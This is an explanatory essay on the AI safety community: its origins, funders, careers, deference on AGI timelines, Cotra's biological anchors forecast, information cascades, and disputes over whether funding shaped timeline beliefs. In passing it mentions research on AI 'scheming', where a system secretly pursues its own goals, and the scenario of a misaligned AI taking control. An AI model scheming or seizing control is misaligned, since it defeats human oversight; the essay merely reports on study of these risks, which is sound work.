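# Beliefs, disagreement and careers in the AI safety community

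## The AI safety community and how its members come to know one another

AI safety is the effort to prevent or reduce harm from artificial intelligence. Read literally, that covers everything from biased hiring software to a machine that escapes human control, but the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that people in the field do not always talk about it so broadly. "The AI safety community" usually refers more narrowly to a network of researchers, funders, forecasters and writers, concentrated in the San Francisco Bay Area and London, who worry most that very capable AI could cause a catastrophe as large as human extinction.

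Many people in the AI safety community think the danger is close. They expect that within a decade, or much sooner, AI will change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Such AI is called transformative AI, a term often used in this debate interchangeably with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do nearly all human cognitive work. Expecting transformative AI soon influences whether students finish their doctorates, which employers researchers will consider and what funders pay for. Those jobs and grants may in turn influence what people expect.

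### From a mailing list to a profession

In *A guide to the AI tribes*, Justen starts the story around 1995 with the Extropians, a mailing list for people who hoped technology would free humanity from its biological limits. Eliezer Yudkowsky joined it as a teenager. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who later wrote *Superintelligence*, and Shane Legg, a future co-founder of DeepMind, were also on it. Yudkowsky at first wanted superhuman AI as fast as possible. By 2001 he was asking how anyone could make such a system benevolent, and he never found an answer that satisfied him. He founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and his blog later grew into LessWrong, a web forum about clear thinking whose regulars call themselves rationalists. In the 2010s LessWrong was the main place where people took AGI seriously, and some of its readers went on to build AI while others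 warned about it. Greg Brockman reportedly organised a LessWrong reading group before he co-founded OpenAI. Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, their first major investor, at a party in 2010.

The community's money came from effective altruism, a movement that began among Oxford philosophers and whose members try to do the most good they can with a given amount of money or time. They first gave mainly to the world's poorest people. Later, many came to think that future generations also count morally, which made preventing extinction look like the most valuable thing anyone could do. The movement's most influential funder is Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, which draws chiefly on the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky was sceptical at first and published a cutting critique of Yudkowsky's institute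 in 2012. He changed his mind over the following years, and in 2016 the foundation made advanced AI an official area for grants. By Justen's count, it has since given more than $530 million to AI safety.

Coefficient Giving also pays for some of the writing about the community. It funds Justen's employer, a centre for AI journalism, and is the main funder of the news site Transformer. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* is nevertheless critical, and it describes in detail the institutions that developed alongside the funding.

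Many newcomers enter through a fellowship, where they spend several months doing safety research under a mentor. Applications to MATS, the best-known fellowship, rose about twentyfold in three years, and its admission rate is now almost as low as Harvard's. Some researchers work on safety teams at frontier AI companies, the firms that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Seven senior OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, reportedly because they did not trust OpenAI's leaders to take safety seriously enough. Other researchers prefer non-profits, such as Redwood Research and Apollo Research, which do safety research, and METR, which evaluates the companies' models.

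People move easily between these places. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from frontier companies, and METR has hired from Coefficient Giving and from 80,000 Hours, a career-advice group with roots in effective altruism. Karnofsky, whose wife Daniela Amodei co-founded Anthropic, joined that company in January 2025. Transformer reported that it would be hard to find a Bay Area safety researcher without close friends, colleagues or lovers in the same office or at a frontier company. Knowing people also helps applicants get in. Alex Altair, who had been vetting applicants for a small research team, said it was much easier to take somebody he already knew than "a random person from the internet".

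### Timelines and deference

A person's *timeline* is a probability distribution over the date when transformative AI arrives, though people often reduce it to a median year. A timeline can also be stated without explicit probabilities. Daniel Filan, one of 17 safety experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety*, gave a wide one, saying he thought human-level AI was possible within ten years and would find it odd if it were more than a hundred years away. *Short timelines* put transformative AI within about ten years or, in usage since 2025, often within about five. Estimates vary a good deal depending on who is asked. *Big Picture AI Safety*, completed in early 2024, cited a survey of 1,714 AI researchers with a median of 2047 and a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, with 154 forecasters, whose median was 2031.

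*Deference* is adopting another person's estimate because you trust their judgement. A student who says 2030 because her mentor says 2030 is deferring. *Independent impressions* (Aird, 2021) defines an *independent impression* as what you would believe if you took no account of what other people believe or how good their judgement is. It can draw on their reasons, but not on the mere fact that they hold a view. If the student studies the mentor's arguments, checks them against the trend in computing power and arrives at 2045, that is her independent impression. Her *all-things-considered view* also gives weight to the mentor's experience and good track record, so she might settle on 2037.

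The distinction predates the present argument about AI. *Independent impression*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, traces it to a 2008 blog comment in which Rolf Nelson complained that there was no accepted term for a person's opinion before it takes account of everyone else's. Most people rightly defer to a doctor, but deference becomes a problem when people report opinions that mix their own judgment with other people's and don't say so. Suppose one researcher reasons her way to an estimate of 2030 and nine colleagues adopt it out of respect for her. A newcomer who polls all ten gets the same answer ten times, but has only one piece of evidence. If he adopts the estimate too, the next newcomer will hear it from eleven people. Economists call this kind of sequence an information cascade.

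### What Ahmed and her colleagues observed

The most direct attempt to observe how such beliefs spread is *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, an ethnography by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues from Princeton: Klaudia Jaźwińska, Amy Winecoff, Archana Ahlawat and Mona Wang. An ethnography describes a group based on close observation of what its members do. The paper appeared in April 2024 in First Monday's special issue *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*. In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the podcast Overthink, Ahmed recalled that the team began in 2022 by asking who did the work funded by the FTX Future Fund, the short-lived foundation of the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried. The team followed forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions, looking for the habits by which members decide what counts as knowledge.

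A Princeton CITP summary lists four sites where members of the AI safety community come to know one another. The first is career advice and web forums. 80,000 Hours ranks problems by how important, tractable and neglected they are, and its job board lists jobs at organisations including OpenAI and Anthropic. On the forums, newcomers find a common reading list, with *Superintelligence* and Toby Ord's *The Precipice* near the top. The second site is AI forecasting, where members turn hunches about the future into dates and probabilities that others can cite. The third is research papers, many of which go straight onto forums without peer review, so people build on one another's ideas very quickly. The fourth is prize competitions, in which a sponsor sets a question and pays for the answers its judges like best.

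Ahmed and her co-authors illustrate the route into the community with a fictional undergraduate. She joins a student group, reads *Superintelligence*, argues on the forums and takes a job building language models at a technology company. She notices only afterwards how much the community has shaped her working life. In Ahmed's experience, people sometimes join the community before they share its beliefs. She kept meeting people who wore effective altruism T-shirts and the like but said they weren't effective altruists and just liked the community.

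The study has limits that affect any conclusion drawn from it. It maps the channels through which beliefs could spread, but does not measure how many people changed their minds through them. It also cannot distinguish students who found the arguments convincing from those who went along with their friends. Finally, it has no comparison group. Trainee climate scientists also have reading lists, mentors and job boards, and this does not show that they are wrong about the climate.

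Ahmed and her co-authors also criticise the community they describe. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, she says she worries about journalists "laundering" the field's ideology through major newspapers, although she also calls most of the people she interviewed very earnest. The special issue's editors told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that its contributors reviewed one another's papers, several of which had struggled elsewhere because reviewers found them too negative or too sweeping. The editors took those objections as pressure not to criticise a powerful community. They may be right, but mutual review among like-minded authors is close to what critics of AI safety complain about. The study is good evidence that the four channels exist, but weak evidence of how much effect each one has.

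### Stopping AI, or working with the companies

Members commonly describe two loose clusters. One wants to stop the development of more capable AI, at least until someone can show that it is safe. This cluster includes MIRI and campaign groups such as PauseAI and ControlAI. The other works with or inside the AI companies, and includes many people Open Philanthropy has funded. Justen sets out the second cluster's reasoning about Anthropic, which is that only a company at the frontier can do the necessary research on the most advanced systems, shame its rivals into better commitments and warn governments with authority when something goes wrong. The first cluster sees Anthropic as another company building a technology that the company itself says may kill everyone.

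Tegmark (2025), in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, divided the community more sharply, into those who would "race to superintelligence safely" and those who would not race at all. People from both sides had signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In 2025 Tegmark helped promote a second statement, which called for a prohibition on superintelligence until it is safe and the public wants it. He offered it to the heads of the American frontier companies, but none of them signed.

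Readers immediately objected that the question would turn a policy disagreement into two tribes, and a response post, *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, called the framing counterproductive. One commenter, who fitted neither camp, favored trying for a global agreement, preparing for the case where it fails, and not expecting a relatively responsible company to stop alone. People who want a halt disagree about what should follow it. An OpenAI employee declined to sign because "superintelligence" has no agreed definition and a ban might drive the work into secrecy, and some Anthropic staff have written openly about their doubts about working there. In the interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety*, seven of the 17 experts accepted to some degree the standard story, in which a misaligned AI takes control, and two explicitly rejected it. The interviewer thought the field was more divided than outsiders would guess.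 Nobody from MIRI was available, so the real range of views is probably wider.

In the same thread, Tegmark reported that someone at a top company would have signed if not for the likely effect on his career. The OpenAI employee answered that signing would not harm anyone there, and that, as far as he knew, colleagues who had backed a contested California AI bill had faced no pushback. Others replied that he could not promise this for the future. The only evidence here is what people said, and the only person said to be afraid is anonymous.

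### Why so much appears on forums

Much of the community's debate takes place on LessWrong, the more selective AI Alignment Forum and preprint servers, where researchers post papers before peer review or without it. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) reviews only peer-reviewed work and acknowledges that this leaves out a significant part of the field.

When AI safety researchers skip peer review, the reason is usually speed. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months. Reviewers are also unpaid, overworked and tempted to have a chatbot do the job. The rest of machine learning has largely moved to preprints too, so safety researchers are not so unusual in this respect. Short timelines are another reason. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, said that somebody who expects AGI in the next two years might feel there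 is no time to write papers. In 2023, David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, collected other explanations from researchers outside universities. They told him that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, that they did not know how to write machine-learning papers, and that they were busy and nobody wanted to write them.

Hilton's remark describes a loop in which people who expect AGI soon have less patience for peer review, and by skipping it they miss one of the few chances for a stranger to challenge that expectation.

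Critics see a serious loss when research appears on forums instead of in journals. A forum can supply detailed criticism within hours, which no journal does, but most of the critics there share the author's assumptions, and full membership of the Alignment Forum depends on winning the trust of existing members. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers from AI safety rediscover existing methods. A group of researchers compared work on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, with the ape-language studies of fifty years ago, which read too much into the animals' behaviour. They noted that most of the scheming papers come from a small, overlapping set of authors who already expect AGI soon. Former OpenAI staff told Transformer that the company's policy, communications and legal reviewers vetted papers for how they would look, and held optimistic claims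 about AI to a much lower standard than claims about its dangers. If they are right, company research tends to understate those dangers, which the forums may overstate.

Two papers offer data on these complaints. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) maps co-authorship among 4,564 researchers who have written more than one paper in AI safety or in AI ethics, the neighbouring field that studies harms such as bias. It finds that researchers mostly write with others in their own field. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counts 2,182 peer-reviewed safety papers between 2020 and 2025, so the field does not avoid review altogether. But 97.1% of these papers went to machine-learning and language-processing venues, and they hardly mention the catastrophic risks that drive the public case for AI safety. Outside reviewers therefore see the field's technical work, but mostly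 don't review its beliefs about how soon and how badly things might go.

Peer review would not solve every problem. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, checked ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, audit or outside attack on its central claim. Navaie coded the papers alone, and the sample is so small that the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28%.

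### Three questions

Since 2019, members' disagreements about timelines have appeared in surveys, grant decisions, bets, resignations and dismissals. For each episode, one can ask whether the belief spread through separate reasoning or trust in a few people, what friendships, funding or jobs people lost by voicing disagreement, and who benefited from which answer. The last question needs the most care, because a person who benefits from a belief may still be right. Evidence of benefit is a reason to check someone's testimony more closely, but it has no bearing on when transformative AI will arrive.

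## Whom people follow on timelines, according to a 2022 survey

By 2022 it had become fashionable in the AI safety community to ask people for their timelines, and to have an answer. In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (2022), Sam Clarke suspected that few people who answered had worked out a date for themselves, and that everything the community knew about timelines might come from the same ten or so people. The post ended with a link to a survey on whom people followed.

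### What 91 forum users answered

In October 2022, 91 users of the EA Forum and LessWrong answered a survey, open to anyone, about whom they deferred to most, second most and third most on AI timelines. They could name themselves if they relied on their independent impression. Clarke (2023) published the results in *Deference on AI timelines*.

The two most common answers were the respondents themselves and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, each given at least twice as often as any other answer. Next came Daniel Kokotajlo (who later led the forecast AI 2027), the safety researcher Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky. Respondents named each of these four at least roughly twice as often as anyone further down.

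A plain count treats a third choice like a first choice, so Clarke and McCaffary also tried giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third. This changed the order a little but not the broad picture. They also grouped people whose views rest on similar assumptions or arguments. Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano, three of the five people respondents named most often, went into one group, along with answers that named Cotra's report instead of Cotra. Yudkowsky and MIRI formed another group, and Kokotajlo was in a group of his own.

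Clarke expected even less variety than this, but suspected that some of the less popular people were deferring to the popular ones. If so, the survey understates how much the community relied on a few people. The respondents also chose to take part, and probably don't represent forum users as a whole. A ranking of three names doesn't show how much weight each one gets, so someone who trusts Cotra almost completely looks the same as someone who slightly prefers her to two others. The form also had no place to record distrust. Geoffrey Miller, commenting on Clarke's original post, described "anti-deference", in which people hear a well-known sceptic of AGI dismiss the idea and become more confident that it is near.

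The high count for "myself" is hard to interpret. Clarke had expected fewer such answers and wondered whether people who had their own view were more eager to respond, because having one is "cool". A commenter added that people may not want to admit to themselves that they have no view, even on an anonymous form.

One respondent, who could not remember writing "inside view" on the form but thought it likely, later said that the answer reflected confusion, some objections to other people's methods, and intuitions that came at least as much from spending time with a group as from weighing evidence. Cotra's forecast of 2040 or 2050 and Kokotajlo's of five or seven years had both "trickled down", although the respondent would have given either forecast less weight if hearing it for the first time. This is one person's recollection, and nobody knows how many of the others who named themselves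 would say the same.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra was best known for *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), in which she tried to estimate when a developer could afford enough computing power to train a transformative AI. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, explains her method in *Grokking bioanchors*.

Cotra first estimated how much computation the training would take with 2020 methods. Nobody had trained such a system, so Cotra used the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible, and looked for ways to measure the computation that had gone into producing it. The unit is a single arithmetic operation. Training GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective. Cotra considered six comparisons, or "anchors", and gave each a weight.

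| Anchor | What training would require | Operations, roughly | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What one brain performs from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A network with the brain's processing power, and feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with feedback after minutes to days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with feedback after weeks to decades | 10³⁷ | 20% |
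| Genome | The brain's processing power, and as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Evolution | What all nervous systems have performed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six figures are far too low. The "horizon" is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the system has made it better. A system that predicts the next word gets feedback at once, while one that runs research projects might wait months for it. Cotra considered the horizon the largest source of uncertainty in the forecast.

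The second step was to work out when somebody could pay for it. Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years, and that better algorithms would halve the amount needed every two to three years. Cotra also assumed that spending would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy. Together, the steps gave transformative AI a probability of about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Cotra later summarised the result in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* as a median of roughly 2050, with about a 15% chance by 2036.

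Many people found Cotra's framework useful even when they disagreed with her numbers, because they could change any assumption and see how the forecast date changed. One reviewer on LessWrong compared it to a proper climate model and thought all discussion of timelines should start from it. It also carried weight because Open Philanthropy had commissioned it and, by the estimate in *Biological Anchors*, probably held most of the money in the field. Yet the draft was over 200 pages long, and Epoch AI thought few people had read all of it. Cotra had warned that her estimates were "very much in flux" and asked readers not to spread the key charts on social media.

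Two months before Clarke's survey, Cotra moved her median from about 2050 to about 2040. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, she explained that the main reason was that an AI able to do most of the work of AI research would speed up everything else, and should be easier to build than one that could do all of science. A respondent who deferred to Cotra in October 2022 might therefore have had either date in mind, depending on when they had last checked her forecast.

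Even 2040 now looks late. According to the retrospective, Cotra was broadly right about the growth of computing power, and most of her error came from assuming that algorithmic efficiency would improve by about 30% a year, when it improved by about 200%. A later version of the model, rerun with measured values, gives 2030. Cotra had acknowledged doing "very little research" on algorithmic progress, and she relied mainly on one paper about image recognition. Everyone who adopted her median also adopted that guess, whether or not they knew about it. Because the mistake made their dates later, deference to Cotra cannot by itself explain why so many people in the community expect transformative AI soon.

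Epoch AI weighed the same forecasts differently. It gave biological anchors half of the total weight among forecasts built on explicit models. Among forecasts based on judgement, it gave 40% to Samotsvety, a team of forecasters, 23% to Metaculus and 17% to Cotra's personal estimate.

### How copied answers mislead

Copied answers can shift a newcomer's estimate and make it look better supported than it is. Suppose two forecasters independently estimate 2050 and 2030. One colleague defers to the first and three defer to the second. A newcomer who asks all six hears 2050 twice and 2030 four times, which averages about 2037. The two independent estimates average 2040, so the newcomer's figure is about three years earlier because the second forecaster has more followers.

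The newcomer still has some reason to lean towards 2030 if each of the three followers compared both arguments and found the second one stronger, but not if they agree with the second forecaster only because they share an office. The newcomer can't tell which is true from the six dates alone.

The order people speak in can do more damage. In the strict sense used in *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), a cascade begins once someone's best choice no longer depends on their own private information. For example, a group might be choosing between "soon" and "late", which seem equally likely at the start. Each member has a private clue that points to the right answer two times in three. They speak in turn, hearing the earlier answers but not the clues behind them.

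The first speaker follows her own clue. If the second speaker's clue disagrees with her answer, the evidence is evenly balanced, and we can assume that he follows his own clue too. If both answer "soon", the odds on "soon" are four to one, because each clue doubles them. A third speaker whose clue points to "late" should halve the odds to two to one, so she still says "soon". The fourth speaker knows that she would have said this whatever her clue was, so he learns nothing from her answer. He faces the same four-to-one odds and makes the same choice, as does everyone after him.

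This happens as soon as either answer leads by two. The first two speakers both give the right answer with probability 2/3 × 2/3, or 4/9, and both give the wrong one with probability 1/9. Otherwise their answers cancel out, and the next two speakers start again from even odds. The right answer is therefore four times as likely as the wrong one to get two ahead first, so the group settles on the wrong answer one time in five. If a speaker with balanced evidence tosses a coin instead, the group is wrong two times in seven.

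Adding more speakers does not help, because the later ones add no new information. If 101 people wrote down their clues before hearing anyone else, the majority would be wrong less than one time in a thousand. Still, nobody in the queue has reasoned badly. A person who always trusted her own clue would be right 67% of the time. Joining the cascade raises that to 80%, but the group then doesn't learn her clue.

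### When people share their reasons

Discussions about timelines differ from this model. There are more than two possible answers, new evidence keeps arriving in public, and people can change their minds. Most importantly, people usually give reasons along with a date, and others can check those reasons. Because Cotra published her assumptions and not just the date 2050, a reader of her 2022 update was able to ask whether she still thought algorithmic efficiency doubled only every two and a half years, when newer data suggested every year. Her assumption about algorithmic efficiency later proved to be the most wrong.

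People may also defer without realizing it. A commenter on Clarke's 2022 post pointed out that when a respected person gives a technical argument for a date, the listener may believe she is weighing the argument when she is really using it as an excuse to trust the speaker. Clarke admitted to having done this "loads". The arguments people hear are also a biased sample, because people who believe in short timelines are more likely to bring up the evidence for them, and listeners partly choose whom to talk to.

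Another commenter recalled that in 2018 more than a dozen people told him AI was about to reach a certain capability. When he asked why, they said that smart people they trusted thought so. He spoke to a couple of those smart people, who were relying on other smart people and on Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. The dozen opinions were therefore little more evidence than a single opinion, but AI did reach the capability about a year later.

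### Saying whom you follow

Few people can avoid deferring to others on timelines. Cotra worked on her draft for more than a year. A student deciding whether to finish a doctorate cannot spend that long, and would probably do worse by trusting a guess made in an afternoon over Cotra's work. Clarke accepted this and proposed that people who give a date should say whose judgement it rests on, and that people who ask for one should also ask how the other person arrived at it. One of Clarke's sample answers is that you follow Cotra because she seems to have thought about it most. Another is that you have no independent view and "honestly don't know who to defer to". In a third, someone has spent half an hour putting their own numbers into Cotra's framework and got 2030, but doesn't know whether they accept all of its assumptions.

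In the example with six people, the norm would let the newcomer see that there were only two estimates. If each speaker in the cascade reported their private clue as well as their answer, later speakers could count all the clues. Some forecasters already do something like this. One wrote in 2026 that, to avoid "deference cascades", he usually states probabilities close to what he would believe without deferring to others.

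The norm also gives critics a definite claim to examine. A former researcher at Yudkowsky's institute later regretted giving people elaborate justifications for working on decision theory in 2016, when the main reason was that Yudkowsky worked on it. Had the researcher said so, anyone who doubted the plan could have questioned Yudkowsky's argument instead of facing what looked like the considered opinion of a whole community. But following the norm means admitting something mildly embarrassing. The commenter with the story about Hassabis had spent a year asking people whom they relied on for timelines, and mostly got no answer.

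More recent data on timelines record the dates people give but not whom they follow. In February 2026 the organisers of a summit on existential risk asked attendees when there would be a 50% chance of AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 2033, and the middle half fell between 2031 and 2036. One commenter objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they already shared a set of views. An organiser largely accepted this but said the attendees still disagreed widely. Nobody can tell how many of the 59 answers are independent estimates, because the data don't show whom the attendees deferred to.

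## Whether funding shaped beliefs about timelines

Researchers may also favour a date for AGI because it suits their funders. In July 2019 Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at MIRI, argued in her essay "The AI Timelines Scam" that money and social pressure made people expect AGI too soon. In December 2025 Yudkowsky argued that Open Philanthropy had expected AGI too late and had spread this mistake through its grants and reputation.

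### Taylor's argument

Taylor first argued that a company that might build AGI in ten years can justify asking for far more money than one that might take eighty. People raising funds therefore have a reason to give early dates, and investors tend to back the people who give them. One of her examples was the Human Brain Project, whose founder, Henry Markram, said in 2009 that a simulated human brain was about ten years away. He later won a very large grant from the European Union, but nobody had simulated a human brain by 2019.

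Some safety researchers said they had technical reasons to expect AGI soon but could not publish them because doing so would help others build it sooner. They may have been right, but outsiders could not distinguish them from researchers who said the same thing without good reasons.

Taylor then looked at how critics fared. Her main case was Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had argued for years that deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI, could not reason. When he repeated this on Twitter, some AI researchers objected that he was claiming credit for something the field already knew. Taylor thought this objection was an inadvertent admission. If experts already knew that deep learning could not reason, then the many technology executives who expected it to produce AGI within ten years had been misled, and the experts were scolding Marcus for saying so.

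If Taylor was right on all three points, people would hear a lot of confident talk about early AGI whether or not AGI was near. She did not treat this as a replacement for the technical debate. She said she would have written a very different essay, or none, if she had thought the technical arguments for early AGI had merit.

### Replies to Taylor

Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, replied that someone could write an equally persuasive essay about pressure to predict late dates. Evidence supports a belief only if it is more likely to turn up when the belief is true. Fundraisers would exaggerate whether AGI were ten years away or a hundred, so their exaggeration is not evidence for either date. It is a reason to ignore what they say and keep the estimate one had before hearing them. Taylor answered that she could not have written the opposite essay without lying, and that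 courts let each side present its own case.

There was also pressure towards long timelines. In 2019 the leading researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun were saying publicly that AGI was far off. Another commenter pointed out that many scientists remembered the "AI winters", when funding collapsed after earlier promises failed, and regarded long timelines as the respectable view. Taylor accepted that people feel some pull towards mainstream opinion, including medium and long timelines.

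Alexander also noted that most of the people he knew who argued for short timelines worked at non-profits, so pressure from investors could not explain their views. One of Taylor's defenders said non-profits and universities had an even stronger motive than companies, because they sell advice and governments need help with a technology that brings great opportunities and great dangers. This explains why a think tank might exaggerate the danger of AI, but not why it would put the danger in 2030 rather than 2060, except that people pay more for advice they need soon.

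A MIRI employee, writing in a personal capacity, compared AGI to the atomic bomb, whose feasibility physicists had good reason not to discuss openly. Someone else suggested as a compromise that a researcher could publish her probabilities and say how much of her case rested on reasons she could not share. If she said that 30% of it was private, outsiders could at least examine the other 70%.

The part of Taylor's essay about Marcus turned out to be the weakest. One of the researchers she had quoted against him wrote to say that she had taken the remark slightly out of context, and she added a note to the essay. The researcher also said that he and Marcus often argued about AGI, and that Marcus expected it sooner than he did. So at least one of Marcus's critics was not criticizing him to protect short timelines.

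People have continued to complain about how the community treats critics since then. In *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, a sceptic wrote in 2025 that the people who keep predicting near-term AGI seemed insular and closed even to gentle criticism. People on the other side of the argument can be harsh too. One commenter objected that Yudkowsky repeatedly called people who had believed in 2050 timelines total fools. *Why does Eliezer make abrasive public comments*, a post from December 2025, asks whether his tone helps AI safety.

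### Yudkowsky's charge against Open Philanthropy

Yudkowsky (2025) believed that Open Philanthropy, and effective altruists at Oxford in particular, had expected AGI too late and underrated the chance that it would ruin humanity. He also believed that these estimates had controlled funding and that Open Philanthropy had promoted them at the expense of better ones. He set out this account in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* and invited insiders to refute it. People had asked him in private for years what he thought of effective altruism, and he felt guilty about criticising it without giving anyone a chance to answer.

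His example for timelines was Cotra's biological anchors report, whose median was 30 years away. His example for risk was a report by Joe Carlsmith, also of Open Philanthropy, which put the chance of catastrophe from power-seeking AI at about 5%. Yudkowsky accused Carlsmith of what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy, in which a forecaster splits an outcome into a chain of steps, gives each a moderate probability and multiplies them. Six steps at 60% each come to less than 5%. That estimate looks cautious, but it may be low only because the forecaster divided the outcome into many steps and overlooked other ways it could happen.

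Yudkowsky said Open Philanthropy staff had told him in person that the two reports represented its view, and that MIRI should address their premises if it wanted money. He would change his mind only if someone showed that, before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, people with shorter timelines or a higher estimate of risk had controlled substantial funding, or that Open Philanthropy had put its reputation behind their views. It was not enough that the organisation tolerated dissent or conceded a 10% chance of AGI by 2036. He compared that concession to a passenger in an expensive suit telling people on a sinking ship that there is a 10% chance it will go down within a week.

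### What the funder and its circle had estimated

Replies to the post brought up most of the relevant figures from before ChatGPT.

| Date | Who | When transformative AI or AGI would arrive | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Karnofsky | More than 10% by 2036 | |
| 2017 | Eight staff of the Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | Medians from 2024 to 2079, with the middle at 2034 | |
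| 2020 | Cotra | Median about 2050 | |
| 2021 | Carlsmith | | About 5% by 2070, raised in May 2022 to over 10% |
| 2021 | Karnofsky | At least 10% by 2036, 50% by 2060 | |
| August 2022 | Karnofsky | | Little sympathy for anyone confident that it was under 10% or over 90% |

Yudkowsky was largely right about Open Philanthropy's timelines. Karnofsky's 50% date was 39 years away, which fits Yudkowsky's memory that leaders who disagreed with Cotra mostly expected AGI even later. In the LessWrong discussion of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a researcher agreed that 30 years and 10% were a fair summary for about 2020. The researcher had worked at CHAI, a Berkeley research centre that Open Philanthropy funded, and knew more than was public.

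He was wrong about Oxford, at least for 2017. Toby Ord and seven colleagues there had each drawn a probability distribution for when AGI would arrive, without seeing one another's. Five of the eight, including Ord, gave at least a 50% chance of AGI by 2034. William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, confirmed that Ord had expected AGI in about 15 years. MacAskill admitted that his own timelines had been wrong, and recalled that people close to Open Philanthropy generally expected AGI sooner than Cotra did.

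Yudkowsky's claim about risk holds up less well. Carlsmith raised his estimate six months before ChatGPT, and in August 2022 Karnofsky treated a confident figure below 10% as unreasonable. It is also hard to say what an organisation believes. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy wrote in *lukeprog's quick takes* that there was no single institutional view. He described his own view, held since 2010, in words close to Yudkowsky's slogan that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies, but he added a condition.

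### Whether the estimates directed the money

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research made the most important objection. He said that Open Philanthropy had aimed most of its AI safety spending at scenarios with timelines shorter than 30 years and risk higher than 10%. Many staff thought those scenarios were more likely than the published reports implied, and many also thought a grant could make the most difference in them.

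A funder can think AGI is probably far off and still spend as if it were coming soon. Suppose it sees a 10% chance that AGI will arrive within 20 years, but thinks a grant made today would do 15 times as much good in that case as it would if AGI came later, because few other people will have had time to work on the problem. The early scenario then contributes 0.1 × 15, or 1.5 units of expected benefit, and the late one contributes 0.9 × 1, or 0.9. More than 60% of the grant's expected value comes from the early scenario, even though the funder considers it unlikely.

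Open Philanthropy did reason this way at the time. Shlegeris quoted a 2016 post in which Karnofsky wrote that he would not have given AI such high priority without the 10% chance of AGI by 2036. The post is better evidence than anyone's memory because Karnofsky wrote it nine years before the dispute. Karnofsky joined the discussion and said that from 2016 to 2022 he had spent significant time asking what the organisation should do if it had ten, five or three years left. He compared himself to a trader, who needs to know whether to buy a share but not the full probability distribution of its future price. He also thought following the people with the shortest timelines would often have led to worse grants, because many of them wanted more money for alignment research and less for policy. He was defending his own record, and nobody can test how those other grants would have turned out.

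Yudkowsky still thought that if grantmakers tell researchers that AGI is probably far off and probably survivable, but that they would like some papers just in case, the resulting papers will do more harm than good. He also doubted that the funder had made people more willing to listen to MIRI, since only ChatGPT seemed to have changed people's minds. Shlegeris pointed out that this was a different claim from the one Yudkowsky had asked people to contradict, which was about which scenarios influenced the grants. Shlegeris had the better evidence on that original claim.

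Yudkowsky's other condition, about publicity, is harder to meet. In early 2023 Open Philanthropy published a report by Tom Davidson that implied considerably shorter timelines than Cotra's. An engineer who worked on it said that the basic model existed by December 2021 and that the report was nearly final before ChatGPT came out. Open Philanthropy had evidently not suppressed the report, but it came out two months too late to meet the condition. Until then, the detailed forecasts an outsider could find from Open Philanthropy were Cotra's, which gave 2050, and an earlier one by Davidson, which gave an even later date.

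### How a funder can influence belief without asking

A funder can shape beliefs about timelines most simply by choosing whom to pay. In a hypothetical group of 100 researchers, half expect AGI around 2035 and half around 2055. The funder finds the 2055 group's proposals more sensible and supports 60% of them, compared with 30% of the 2035 group's. It then pays 30 people who expect the later date and 15 who expect the earlier one. Nobody has changed their mind, but a newcomer who meets only people with grants will hear the later date twice as often.

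A funder's staff and advisers also affect which arguments it hears. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) described philanthropy as driven by many judgement calls, and said he had changed his mind about the risks of advanced AI, among other subjects. In a description included in the LessWrong copy of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, he named the technical advisers he relied on most in 2016 as Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, all close friends he had met through effective altruism and the charity evaluator GiveWell. He warned that they were fairly junior and not a representative sample of researchers. Amodei and Olah later co-founded Anthropic. Karnofsky has acknowledged that his wife's shares in Anthropic and OpenAI are a conflict of interest, and does not claim that they leave his views unaffected.

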